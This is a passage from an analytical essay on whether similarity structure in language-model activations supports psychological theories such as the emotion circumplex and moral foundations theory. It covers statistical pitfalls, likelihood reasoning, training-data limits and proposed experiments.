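Simple mistakes, such as including the diagonal of the cosine matrix, can also produce a fit. The diagonal entries are always 1 because they compare each concept with itself, so they aren't evidence for any theory. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* warns that including them can create convincing correlations between unrelated datasets. For Reblitz-Richardson's published cosines from the eighth layer of the smallest model, including the diagonal raises the correlation with the individualizing and binding groups from 0.06 to 0.55.

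A subtler problem is that some features take up much more of a network's activations than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations just before the output and the hard one for about 5%.

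As a result, the first two principal components showed only the easy feature. A network that computed both features also looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Features that were rare in the training data also accounted for less of the variation than common ones.

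Valence, or how pleasant a passage is, is probably easier to compute than whether a character feels envy or contempt, and it matters in far more text. It could therefore dominate the principal components and make the circumplex fit well, even if a model relied just as much on finer distinctions between emotions.

This weakens the inference that what takes up the most variation matters most to the output, though the fit can still be right as a description of the activations, since the dominance is real. In the 2024 experiments, changing a network's answer about the hard feature took a much smaller push than changing its answer about the easy one. Steering doesn't solve the problem by itself, because researchers usually steer along directions that this kind of analysis has already picked out. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, because most of the networks were small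 and some image networks had the opposite bias, with shape outweighing colour even though colour was easier to learn.

### Layers and flexible theories

A theory tested at every layer of a 16-layer model has 16 chances to do well. If the layers were independent and neither theory was better, the probability of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but researchers can also choose among methods for finding directions and averaging activations. One layer can make a large difference, as it did for the arousal correlation in Hollowell's smallest model.

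The best layer can also depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. They suggest that the first layer did well partly because individual words were easier to identify there. The dominant feature can also change between layers. When Lampinen and colleagues trained models on strings of nested brackets, nesting depth accounted for the most variation midway through the network, but a simpler feature accounted for the most near the output.

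A theory can also fit better because it is more flexible. Suppose one theory predicts the cosines of the 15 pairs formed by six foundations with one adjustable weight, and its rival uses five. With k weights and n pairs of pure noise, the expected share of variation explained is k/(n − 1), which is 7% for the first theory and 36% for the second. The second theory would have a correlation of about 0.6 with random numbers. A theory that offers more categories or dimensions to match against has a similar advantage, as in Du and colleagues' comparison of emotion categories with dimensions.

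Researchers usually address this with cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the data and scoring the theory on the rest. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a version that leaves some people and some items out of the fitting, so that a theory can't score higher by fitting the quirks of either.

### A fair comparison

Researchers who make these comparisons can reply that all of these faults are correctable. They can add that the design of a test doesn't guarantee the result its theory predicts. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences came from moral foundations theory, for example, and the theory's two groups still didn't appear. A fair contest between moral foundations theory and morality as cooperation might go like this:

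1. Supporters of each theory write half of the sentences. Other people then sort every sentence into both sets of categories, so that the neglected father can count as care for one theory and family for the other. The researchers report the fit on each half separately, and add some text that nobody wrote for either theory.
2. They estimate the reliability of each theory's items by comparing random halves, and drop items from the better-measured theory until the two match.
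3. Each side commits to a predicted matrix with the same number of adjustable weights, and the researchers score both on concepts they left out when setting those weights. Supporters of morality as cooperation would have to decide what their theory implies about distances, which it currently leaves open.
4. The researchers choose the layers, the method for finding directions and the score before they look at any results.
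5. They run the same procedure on control concepts that neither theory covers, and check how much of each theory's fit remains after controlling for the sentences' wording and settings.
6. They plant a known structure in the data and check that the test finds it.

Checking whether a test can detect a known structure matters most when the test finds nothing. Researchers could add a small shared component to the activations for each group of concepts a theory predicts, run the whole procedure, and count how often it picks that theory. Lin did something similar with simulated patients. The test detected strong symptom structure in 94% of simulated samples of 189 people, but moderate structure in only 15%. In the real interviews, it found no structure beyond what the wording explained, which was good evidence against strong structure but almost none against moderate structure.

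Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not running such a check for the individualizing and binding groups. With only six foundations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so the check would have failed at the usual 5% threshold however strong the planted groups were. Adding a seventh concept would lower that minimum to 0.03, because there are 35 ways to split seven concepts into groups of three and four.

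Confounds that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove them from complex material such as photographs, and the same is probably true of text. They recommend testing on more varied material, and on items for which the rival accounts make contrasting predictions. The neglected father is one such item, because the theories disagree about whether his case belongs with those of neglected strangers or with other family obligations. If one theory kept fitting better on items like this, across sentences by different writers, the result would be hard to blame on any one set of items.

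## How far a better fit can raise confidence in each reading

All four readings have some support, but the arguments so far don't establish how much a better fit should change our confidence in them. Philosophers of science measure support with the law of likelihood. A result supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The philosopher Elliott Sober, one of the rule's best-known defenders, holds that testing is contrastive, meaning that researchers always test a hypothesis against a rival.

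Hypotheses rarely give a probability for a result without further assumptions, and Sober adds that researchers need grounds for those assumptions that don't depend on either hypothesis being true. The condition is awkward for this field. A psychologist might assume that people with separate moral concerns would write in a way that gives a model separate moral directions, but that assumption needs support from outside the theory of separate concerns. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II*, argues that Sober's criterion fails as a general definition of empirical significance, but the advice to support assumptions independently doesn't depend on that definition.

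Strong support can still leave a hypothesis improbable. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* uses the example of a tuberculosis test that is right 99% of the time. A positive result favours tuberculosis over its absence by 99 to 1. But if only one person in 10,000 has the disease, a randomly chosen person who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of having it. To get from support to belief, we also need the odds we started with:

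odds after = odds before × P(result | hypothesis 1) / P(result | hypothesis 2)

### A lopsided test and a balanced one

Suppose we think two theories of personality are equally likely to be the truer account of people, and researchers find that theory 1 fits a model better. Theory 1's vocabulary is much more common in the training text, so it would probably have fitted better even if theory 2 were truer of people. With invented numbers, say the probability of this result is 0.9 if theory 1 is truer and 0.8 if theory 2 is. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, which raises our confidence in theory 1 from 50% to 53%.

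Now suppose the researchers balance the frequency of the two vocabularies and the test items, which removes theory 1's head start. A better fit for theory 1 now has a probability of 0.8 if theory 1 is truer and 0.3 if theory 2 is. The ratio is about 2.7, and our confidence rises to 73%. Theory 1 could fit better by the same margin in both tests, but in this one it was less likely to do so if theory 2 were truer.

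In the lopsided test, a win for theory 2 would be much more informative than a win for theory 1. Its probability is 0.1 if theory 1 is truer and 0.2 if theory 2 is, so our confidence in theory 1 would fall from 50% to 33%. A win for theory 1, the expected result, would raise that confidence by only 3 points. Cutler and Condon's failure to find neuroticism and openness is a similarly unexpected result, since the training text describes both traits.

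### A separate rival for each reading

The model reading and the text reading may both be true, so to see how far a better fit supports each one, we have to compare it with its own rival. A model's concepts may be arranged as theory 1 says because the text follows that pattern, and the text may follow it because people do. The test may also have exaggerated the result.

| Reading | Rival |
|---|---|
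| The model's concepts are arranged more as theory 1 says | They are arranged more as theory 2 says |
| Theory 1 is truer of people | Theory 2 is truer of people |
| The training text favours theory 1 | The training text favours theory 2 |
| The test produced the result | Other reasonable tests of the same model would agree |

Another invented example shows how a better fit supports a claim about the model more strongly than one about the training text, and a claim about people least of all. Suppose the training text has a 0.65 probability of favouring whichever theory is truer of people, the model's arrangement has a 0.9 probability of favouring the same theory as the text, and the test has a 0.8 probability of correctly identifying the theory that the arrangement favours. We start with even odds between the two theories at each stage, and the test finds that theory 1 fits better.

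| Claim | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's arrangement favours theory 1 | 50% | 80% |
| The training text favours theory 1 | 50% | 74% |
| Theory 1 is truer of people | 50% | 57% |

The 74% is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, where the second term covers cases in which two errors cancel out. The 57% comes from applying the same calculation to the 74% one step further back, which gives 0.65 × 0.74 + 0.35 × 0.26.

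We still think the test had an 80% chance of picking the right theory, because in this example a bad test would have been just as likely as a good one to favour theory 1. We could learn more about the test only by running a second one with different items or methods.

The figure of 0.65 depends on what the theory is about. For a theory of how people conceive of traits, it might be 0.9, and our confidence would rise to 69%. For a theory about the evolutionary origins of moral judgment, it might be just above 0.5, and even an excellent fit would hardly raise our confidence.

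### The limit set by the training text

In this example, a perfect model and a perfect test would still leave us only 65% confident that theory 1 is truer of people, because that is all the text itself can tell us. The general version of this limit is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let P be the facts about people, D the training data and A the model's activations. I(P; A) is the mutual information between P and A, or how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other on average. We can split up the information that D and A together carry about P in two ways:

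I(P; D) + I(P; A | D) = I(P; A) + I(P; D | A)

If facts about people reach the model only through its training data, then for someone who already has all the data, the activations add nothing about people. The term I(P; A | D) is therefore zero. The last term can't be negative, so

I(P; A) ≤ I(P; D)

In the example, settling which theory is truer takes one bit of information. The text carries 0.066 bits and the test result 0.015.

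Training data here means everything people contributed to the model's parameters, including web pages, books, the example conversations people write for instruction training, and the ratings they give to a model's answers. It also includes text written by other models, which passes on information from those models' own data. The survey correlations used to train SurveyBot3000 count too, which is why that model's limit was higher than an ordinary language model's.

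The researchers also add information when they run the test. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the limit for observations and background information together. In these studies, the background includes the test sentences, the word lists and any human ratings used to fit the axes. If a psychologist writes the sentences with real people in mind, the similarity matrix may reflect facts about people that the model never learned.

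The limit may be quite high, since a trillion words written by millions of people contain far more information about them than a survey does. But people rarely put some things into words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the same theorem to models that receive records only as descriptions, and argues that describing something in language permanently loses detail.

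Colour is a useful comparison because there is an independent map of how much colours differ to the human eye. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that text-only models arrange colours compactly, and partly in the same way across languages, but that the arrangement matches the perceptual map only weakly. Karkada and colleagues are more optimistic, citing work that found hues arranged in a circle and calling this a form of perceptual grounding. Both may be right, because a model could put the hues in the correct order but get the distances wrong. We also can't tell from a weak match whether the text lacked the information or the models failed to extract it.

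A psychologist could still learn something new about people from a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet are much more useful in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on how much computing the observer can do, and computation can increase it. The evidence that writers treat generosity and patience as related may be scattered over millions of passages, too many for anyone to read. A model gathers that evidence into one cosine, which makes it easier to use, but the evidence still comes from the text.

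### Agreement among models

Researchers often repeat a test on many models, as Yu and colleagues did with 14. Suppose that theory 1 in the example above fitted all 14 better. If each model were an independent piece of evidence about people, our confidence in theory 1 would rise to 98%. But if all 14 learned from the same text, their agreement can only make us surer of which theory fits that text better, and our confidence can't go above 65%. Two agreeing models would raise it to 62%, and any beyond the fifth would add almost nothing. Even these limited gains are overstated, because they assume that the test's errors are independent across models. If every model is tested on the same badly chosen sentences, they may all give the same wrong result.

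The training data of real models overlaps heavily, though it isn't identical. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) note in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through other models' outputs. They ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is really about this one dataset.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models agree on errors more often, so using better models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best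 single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer relation, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. But much of this correlation could come from how the paper calculates error. It subtracts the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

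These studies looked at answers, but Schiekiera and colleagues found that activations for nouns are also similar across models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that a stable layout across models would be one that models tend to learn when trained to predict text. Agreement between models is good evidence for that claim, since it makes the layout unlikely to be a quirk of one model. It would be better evidence about people if the models had learned from different text.

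### What each change to the text should do

These examples use invented probabilities because nobody knows how often a false theory fits better than a true one. Experiments that change the training text could help measure how often this happens, and they would also distinguish between some of the readings.

| Experiment | If writing about the theory causes the fit | If ordinary usage causes it | If the test causes it |
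|---|---|---|---|
| Remove texts that name the theory | Fit drops | Little change | Little change |
| Train on text older than the theory | Fit disappears | Fit remains if usage was similar | Little change |
| Train in other languages | Fit depends on how much people write about the theory in each | Fit varies with usage | Translated items give a similar fit |
| Plant an invented theory | Describing it is enough | It fits only if words are used as it predicts | It may fit before anyone plants it |
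| Compare a famous weak theory with an obscure strong one | The famous one wins | The one closer to usage wins | The one the items suit wins |

The table has no column for the view that a fit supports the theory, because that view explains the fit through ordinary usage. It also predicts that the same usage should recur wherever people have the same psychology, including in other centuries and languages.

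### Removing texts that name the theory

No published study seems to have removed a psychological theory from a model's training text and measured the fit again. Researchers could train one model after deleting every document that names the theory or reproduces its questionnaire, and a comparison model after deleting the same amount of random text.

Similar experiments on facts and grammar show how hard it is to remove information completely from training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed only the sentences in which a fact's subject and object appeared together. The model still got many of the facts right in Persian, perhaps because it connected terms from neighbouring sentences, so the researchers relied mainly on removing the subject's name altogether. *Rewriting History* (2025) finds that a model is consistently less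 likely to learn a fact when relevant documents are removed, but sometimes learns it anyway.

*Under the Influence* (2026) describes two conflicting results on grammar. In one, models could handle phrases such as "a beautiful five days" even after researchers removed all such phrases from the training data, because the models generalized from related ones. In the other, researchers inserted made-up words and found that models learned only from direct examples. So if a fit remained after researchers removed textbooks from the training data, the model might have rebuilt the pattern from ordinary usage, or the researchers might have missed some textbooks.

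In Karkada and colleagues' work, the months still formed a circle after a deletion of this kind, and their mathematics explains why. Removing the links among a few words matters less when more words carry the pattern, whether it is seasonal or psychological.

An easier check requires no retraining. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) adapts classic psychology experiments for models and compares results with and without a label for what is being tested. One effect appeared only with the label, and another did not depend on it. Researchers could similarly measure how well a theory fits with and without its name in the prompt, although a model may use what it learned from textbooks even when the prompt doesn't name the theory.

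### Text older than the theory

Researchers can already test models trained on text from before most of these theories existed. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion words and word fragments of English published before 1931. They also trained a modern counterpart on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Both models are available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page.

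Cutler and Condon suggested in 2022 that language models could help researchers study personality structure in historical contexts, but nobody seems to have compared psychological theories using Talkie's activations. If a theory from the 1990s fitted Talkie as well as it fits the modern twin, textbooks about the theory couldn't explain the fit. Usage still could, because writers in 1900 and 2020 may share mistaken ideas about people. Some theories also have older roots. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed dimensions much like valence and arousal in the 1890s, so text from before 1931 already contains the circumplex's main idea.

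Text from after a model's cutoff date can also leak into its training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations because modern material slipped through the filters. Researchers should use the base version, since the conversational version was also trained on ratings and chats from Claude models.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows how hard it is to verify a model's training cutoff from the outside. It tested how well a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 predicted chronicles of each year. The predictions worsened gradually, starting before 1840, partly because the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. Other models trained on older text showed a similar decline whether or not their text stopped at 1840. For a psychological theory, a more direct check would be whether the model can fill in missing words from the theory's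 questionnaire.

If the fit were worse in Talkie than in its modern twin, the result would be harder to interpret than if the fit were equally good, because the two models' training texts differ in more than date. Talkie's text comes from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's text also includes many patents and law reports.

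Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, make the same point about all available historical models. They used Talkie to study the moral psychology of people living now. In their experiment, 240 people predicted how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Talking to Talkie and predicting its judgments reduced people's tendency to think the past was more moral than the present. Yakura and colleagues warn that conversations with Talkie don't establish what people in 1930 believed, and the same warning applies to its activations.

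Researchers could repeat the test with other historical models trained on different collections of text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion words and word fragments. The models in *ProgressGym* (2024) are less suitable because they are versions of Llama 3 trained further on historical text, so they still contain what Llama 3 learned from the modern web.

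### Other languages

Most evidence from other languages, including Wu and colleagues' emotion maps, comes from models that learned several languages together, so some agreement between the languages is unsurprising. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) finds only partial overlap between the valence directions for different languages. The cosine was 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and 0.16 between English and French. Since the researchers used only nine emotion stories, some of the difference may be noise.

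A stronger test would use items written by native speakers and a separate model trained on each language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a step in this direction, with models trained from scratch on pre-1918 Polish. But a modern English model would differ from these in both language and period, so either could explain a difference in fit.

### Planting an invented theory

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to planting a theory. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree of categories. They then wrote sentences giving each entity nonsense properties. The sentences never mentioned the tree, but entities closer together in it shared more properties. These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the text used to continue training open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

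Afterwards, a clustering algorithm recovered the whole tree from the activations of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It couldn't do so before the training, so the names hadn't produced the result. The models' predictions also followed the tree: when a model learned a new property of one entity, it gave that property a higher probability for the entity's nearest relative than properties of more distant entities. This difference disappeared without the shared properties.

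So text alone can make a theory fit almost perfectly, even when the theory describes no real people or things. If the text follows a theory about people, the probability of a good fit can be close to 1 even if the theory is false. However, the experiment planted a pattern of word usage, not a description of a theory, so it doesn't show that describing a theory in encyclopedia articles would change how the model arranges the words the theory is about.

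Two further results suggest that planting a false theory of morality would be harder. First, models that had learned one grouping of the entities learned a conflicting grouping less well, and a language model has already learned an arrangement of words such as "loyalty" and "care" from billions of sentences. Second, the effect on predictions faded once the models stopped seeing the sentences. Sobotka and colleagues' tree was also small, balanced and free of exceptions, unlike any real theory of morals or personality.

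Researchers could plant a false theory in a model by training it further on invented articles and textbooks. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), such documents work best when they are consistent and state the false claim directly, while realism and credible sources matter much less. But this training can itself disturb the measurements. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds traces of the planted material across a range of false facts. Mixing in ordinary text reduces these traces but also makes the model adopt the claim somewhat less well. Researchers should therefore train a comparison model on equally repetitive textbooks about an unrelated subject.

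### A famous weak theory and an obscure strong one

Comparing the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 personality types, with HEXACO would be a good way to test whether fame makes a theory fit a model's internals better. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) notes that personality researchers criticize the reliability and validity of Myers-Briggs, but that computer scientists still often use it to classify text. HEXACO is much less widely known, and Geng and colleagues note that studies of trait words in different languages recover its six factors. Nobody seems to have compared the two using a model's activations.

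Both theories include extraversion, so researchers would have to score them on pairs of traits about which the theories disagree. We would learn little from a win for Myers-Briggs, since it would be likely whether fame or accuracy mattered more. A win for HEXACO would be more surprising and more informative, much like theory 2's win in the lopsided test.

Astrology could provide a further check, because it is false but people have written a great deal about the character of each star sign. Researchers could measure how much better a model's internals fit the traditional traits of each sign than randomly reassigned traits. If that margin were as large as a respected theory's margin over its rival, the respected theory's better fit would be weak evidence that it is true of people.

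## Moral foundations: do separate directions favour a theory of several foundations?

The two main studies of moral concepts inside language models found broadly similar geometry but drew different conclusions from it. Yu and colleagues write that their results offer "computational support for pluralist theories of morality over single-dimension harm-based accounts", by which they mean moral foundations theory over dyadic morality. Reblitz-Richardson takes no side in that dispute, and concludes that models represent the foundations as distinct but related, with no sign that they fall into individualizing and binding groups.

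To support one theory over another, researchers need a measure derived from each. Yu and colleagues have no ratings of how harmful each act seems, no direction for perceived harm, and no prediction about how a harm-based model would arrange its concepts. Their closest measure is the care direction, which comes partly from scenes such as a girl laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines. Dyadic morality also counts perceived damage to a nation or a soul as harm, so the care direction covers only part of what the theory means by harm.

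They are more cautious in their appendix, where they decline to treat the geometry as a direct test of moral foundations theory and leave open how it relates to dyadic morality.

### Separate from ordinary rule-breaking

The pluralist claim depends mainly on the foundations having separate directions. Yu and colleagues started with published one-sentence scenarios and had GPT-5 mini write more, for a total of over 200 per foundation and over 200 for social norms (breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs). Each foundation's direction is the average activation for its own scenarios minus the average for the social-norm scenarios. They then tested seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on Reddit posts. In all 35 combinations of model and foundation, posts labelled with the foundation scored higher along its direction than non-moral posts did.

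Most passed by small margins. If we pick one post about loyalty and one non-moral post at random, the loyalty post scores higher 56% of the time in the median base model, where 50% would mean no separation. For authority, the foundation with the clearest separation, the figure is 61%. These figures come from each model's best layer among those where the moral posts scored higher. In the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the non-moral posts scored higher at about a third of the layers. Any two sets of posts differ in topic and tone, so even a random direction might separate them slightly at its best layer. Yu and colleagues report no random baseline for this test.

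A bigger problem is that a model which represented nothing except harm could pass too. Suppose its activations for a text were

h = s·u + noise

where s is how harmful the act is and u is one fixed direction. A foundation's direction would then be

v = (average harm in its scenarios − average harm in the social-norm scenarios) × u

If the model represented only a single harm dimension, and moral violations were more harmful than breaches of convention, all five directions would be identical once rescaled to length 1. They would still separate moral posts from non-moral ones, so the 35 passes don't count against a single harm dimension.

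The distances between foundations are more relevant. Across all 14 models, the distance between loyalty and authority was only 0.06 to 0.27 times the spread within each, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no model separates the two well. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that models divide morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". Most of the models have at most three clusters: care, sanctity, and a group combining the other three foundations. Even these clusters might lie along one line, with the combined group in the middle. If so, the distance from care to sanctity would roughly equal the sum of their distances to the combined group, which Yu and colleagues could check from the distances they already have.

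In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a harder task: sorting sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations, using activations from a Llama 3.1 model. Its best accuracy was 65.6%, against 10% for guessing. The activations therefore carry a good deal of information about which foundation a sentence concerns and whether it describes a virtue or a vice. But the sentences were built around words from dictionaries of moral terms, such as "compassion", so the probe may have learned to recognise some of those words.

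### Steering along the foundations

Steering can show that a direction affects a model's output, but to support pluralism, the direction must also affect the right foundation and leave the others mostly unchanged. Yu and colleagues report how far each direction moved the ratings for its own foundation. A general direction for moral seriousness would have raised all of those ratings, so the 68 successes out of 70 don't show that there are five separate controls. They also searched every layer and kept the best one that passed, so a success means at least one layer gave a roughly straight-line response over seven steering strengths.

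A further experiment tests the structure of moral foundations theory more directly. Yu and colleagues steered the models along the difference between care and authority, then gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Pushing towards care should raise concern for other people's welfare and lower attachment to tradition and conformity. The values moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases (six outcomes in each of 14 models). However, two of the six outcomes are averages that include some of the others, so the successes are not all independent. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

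This result suggests that the contrast between care and authority holds beyond the original scenarios. But it doesn't favour a theory of several foundations over one based on harm, because Schein and Gray accept that people hold different values, and a supporter of dyadic morality would also expect someone who cares less about authority to be less attached to tradition.

Yu and colleagues also broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders, tools that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, care split into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress. If separability were enough to make something a foundation, care would be two foundations, and further splitting would presumably produce more. Some of the features are also only loosely related to morality, such as one they list under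 authority that responds to job titles like "assistant professor".

### Five dimensions and a shared component

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three ways a model might arrange the foundations. They could collapse into one direction that only marks text as moral, be isolated in directions at right angles to one another, or be integrated, meaning distinct but with something in common. The OLMo models, which have up to about 7 billion parameters, show the third pattern. The average cosine between their foundation directions is 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral controls.

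A second measure in the study, effective dimensionality, gives less direct support for several foundations than it may seem to. It is the number of principal components needed to cover 90% of the variation among the six directions, and it was five, the highest possible value, in every layer of every model. The maximum is five because researchers subtract the average of the six directions before computing the components, which makes the centred directions add up to zero. Any five of them therefore determine the sixth, so together they span at most five dimensions.

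Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this ceiling but still takes a score of five to rule out collapse. In fact nearly collapsed directions can also score five. Suppose all six have the same cosine c with one another, so that each can be written as

dᵢ = √c·m + √(1 − c)·eᵢ

where m is a direction they all share, and e₁ to e₆ are at right angles to m and to one another. Subtracting the average removes m completely. What remains varies equally in five dimensions, each with 20% of the variation, so four components cover only 80% and the score is five. This holds even if c is 0.99. An untrained model scored five as well. The evidence against collapse is the low average cosine.

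With the cosine c at 0.26, the same formula puts about 26% of each direction's squared length along the shared direction and 74% outside it. A supporter of a harm-based theory can cite the shared portion as evidence, and a pluralist can cite the rest. But some of the 74% must come from topic, wording and noise. The 26% also depends on the method, since taking differences of means gives noticeably higher cosines than training probes.

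The non-moral controls (sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) are also an odd comparison for the shared part, because they have little to do with one another. The six foundations all concern right and wrong, so we should expect them to share something. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six illnesses or six sports, probably would too, and would make a better control. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a different gap, which is that no control tested whether the shared part is just emotional charge.

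The study's best evidence for content specific to each foundation comes from moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 scenarios, each setting one foundation against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each of the 15 types of dilemma and measured how much of it lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes formed by two unrelated foundations. The shared component can't easily explain this difference, because it is present in both planes. Vocabulary might explain it, since dilemmas about authority presumably mention rules and superiors, as ordinary sentences about authority do.

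Reblitz-Richardson also ran the steering comparison that the other study lacked. Removing a foundation's direction from the 7-billion-parameter model changed text about that foundation more than text about the others at every layer tested, and adding the direction had a similarly selective effect. This is some evidence for separate foundations, or at least for separate subjects. But Reblitz-Richardson calls the results preliminary, because the study did not test random directions for comparison and the largest effects came from pushes far outside the model's normal range.

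### The individualizing and binding groups

Moral foundations theory makes a more specific prediction than separability, which is that care, fairness and liberty should lie close together, as should loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the cosines at the eighth layer of the smallest OLMo model:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
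| Fairness | | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
| Liberty | | | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.329 | 0.242 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.298 |

The six pairs of foundations within the same group have an average similarity of 0.265, only slightly above the 0.260 average for the nine pairs that cross between groups. The three binding pairs average 0.290 and the three individualizing pairs 0.240, so the individualizing foundations are less similar to one another than they are, on average, to the binding ones. Liberty is the main exception to the theory, since it is closer to authority and loyalty than to care or fairness, possibly because sentences about oppression tend to involve people with power.

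To get a p-value, Reblitz-Richardson compared this difference of 0.005 with the differences for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose the first group, but swapping the two groups gives the same score, so each score appears twice and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The actual split ranks fourth of the ten distinct splits, so p = 8/20, or 0.40. The highest-scoring split at this layer puts care, fairness and loyalty in one group, with a difference of 0.030. Some split had to score highest, and no theory discussed here predicts that grouping.

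The test could never have reached the usual 5% threshold, so missing it isn't evidence against the theory. But if the grouping were strong, the predicted split should still have ranked first at most layers. It never ranked above fourth at any of the smallest model's 16 layers, and its median p-value was 0.55, the average we would expect for an arbitrary grouping. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so these are far from 16 separate tests. Even so, the ranks make a strong grouping unlikely in this model, at least for these sentences, though a weak one remains possible.

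Reblitz-Richardson reports a different pattern, with care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. But in all three layers for which the study gives full matrices, the cosine between care and sanctity is below the average for all pairs (0.195 against 0.262 at the last layer), and sanctity's nearest neighbour is authority. The clustering method may be putting care and sanctity together mostly because neither fits with the tight group of loyalty, authority and liberty, which would agree with Yu and colleagues' models, where care and sanctity each stand apart. The pair could also easily share a cluster by chance. If the method divides six concepts into two clusters, any given pair ends up together by chance between 40% and 67% of the time, depending on the sizes of the clusters.

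Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to "corpus statistics" without measuring the corpus. The argument is that two models with different designs arrange the foundations similarly, so the arrangement probably comes from their training text. But the two models also processed the same test sentences, which could explain the similarity equally well.

Clustering the moral sentences without labels didn't reveal a rival structure either. The clusters barely matched the foundations, but they were also poorly separated, scoring 0.06 to 0.08 on a measure where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters. The activations may not fall into clear groups of any kind.

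### What a harm-based theory predicts

Separate foundation directions are compatible with Schein and Gray's harm-based theory, dyadic morality. The theory is about how people come to judge an act immoral, which is compatible with their being able to tell disloyalty from impurity. Schein and Gray compare the foundations to genres of music, and a model could easily distinguish jazz from opera even if people enjoyed both for the same reason. The geometry would count against a stricter theory, which some people may hold, that moral concepts differ only in how much harm they involve. If that were true, all the foundation directions would coincide, and cosines of 0.26 would be very surprising.

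Pluralists can accept that the directions are related. Yu and colleagues cite questionnaire research in which the foundations are distinguishable but correlated, so we would expect the directions to share a component if moral foundations theory were true.

| Possible finding | Several foundations | Harm-based morality |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations have separable directions | Expected | Expected, since they concern different subjects |
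| The directions share a component | Expected, since people's scores on the foundations correlate | Expected |
| The shared component tracks how harmful people find each act | Possible but not required | Expected |
| Removing a harm direction weakens the model's moral judgments | Mostly those about care | Those about loyalty and sanctity too |

The two studies provide evidence only for the first two rows, where the theories agree. If the probability of finding both separable directions and a shared component is 0.95 under a theory of several foundations and 0.90 under a harm-based one, then finding both raises our confidence in several foundations from 50% to 51%. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the result decisive.

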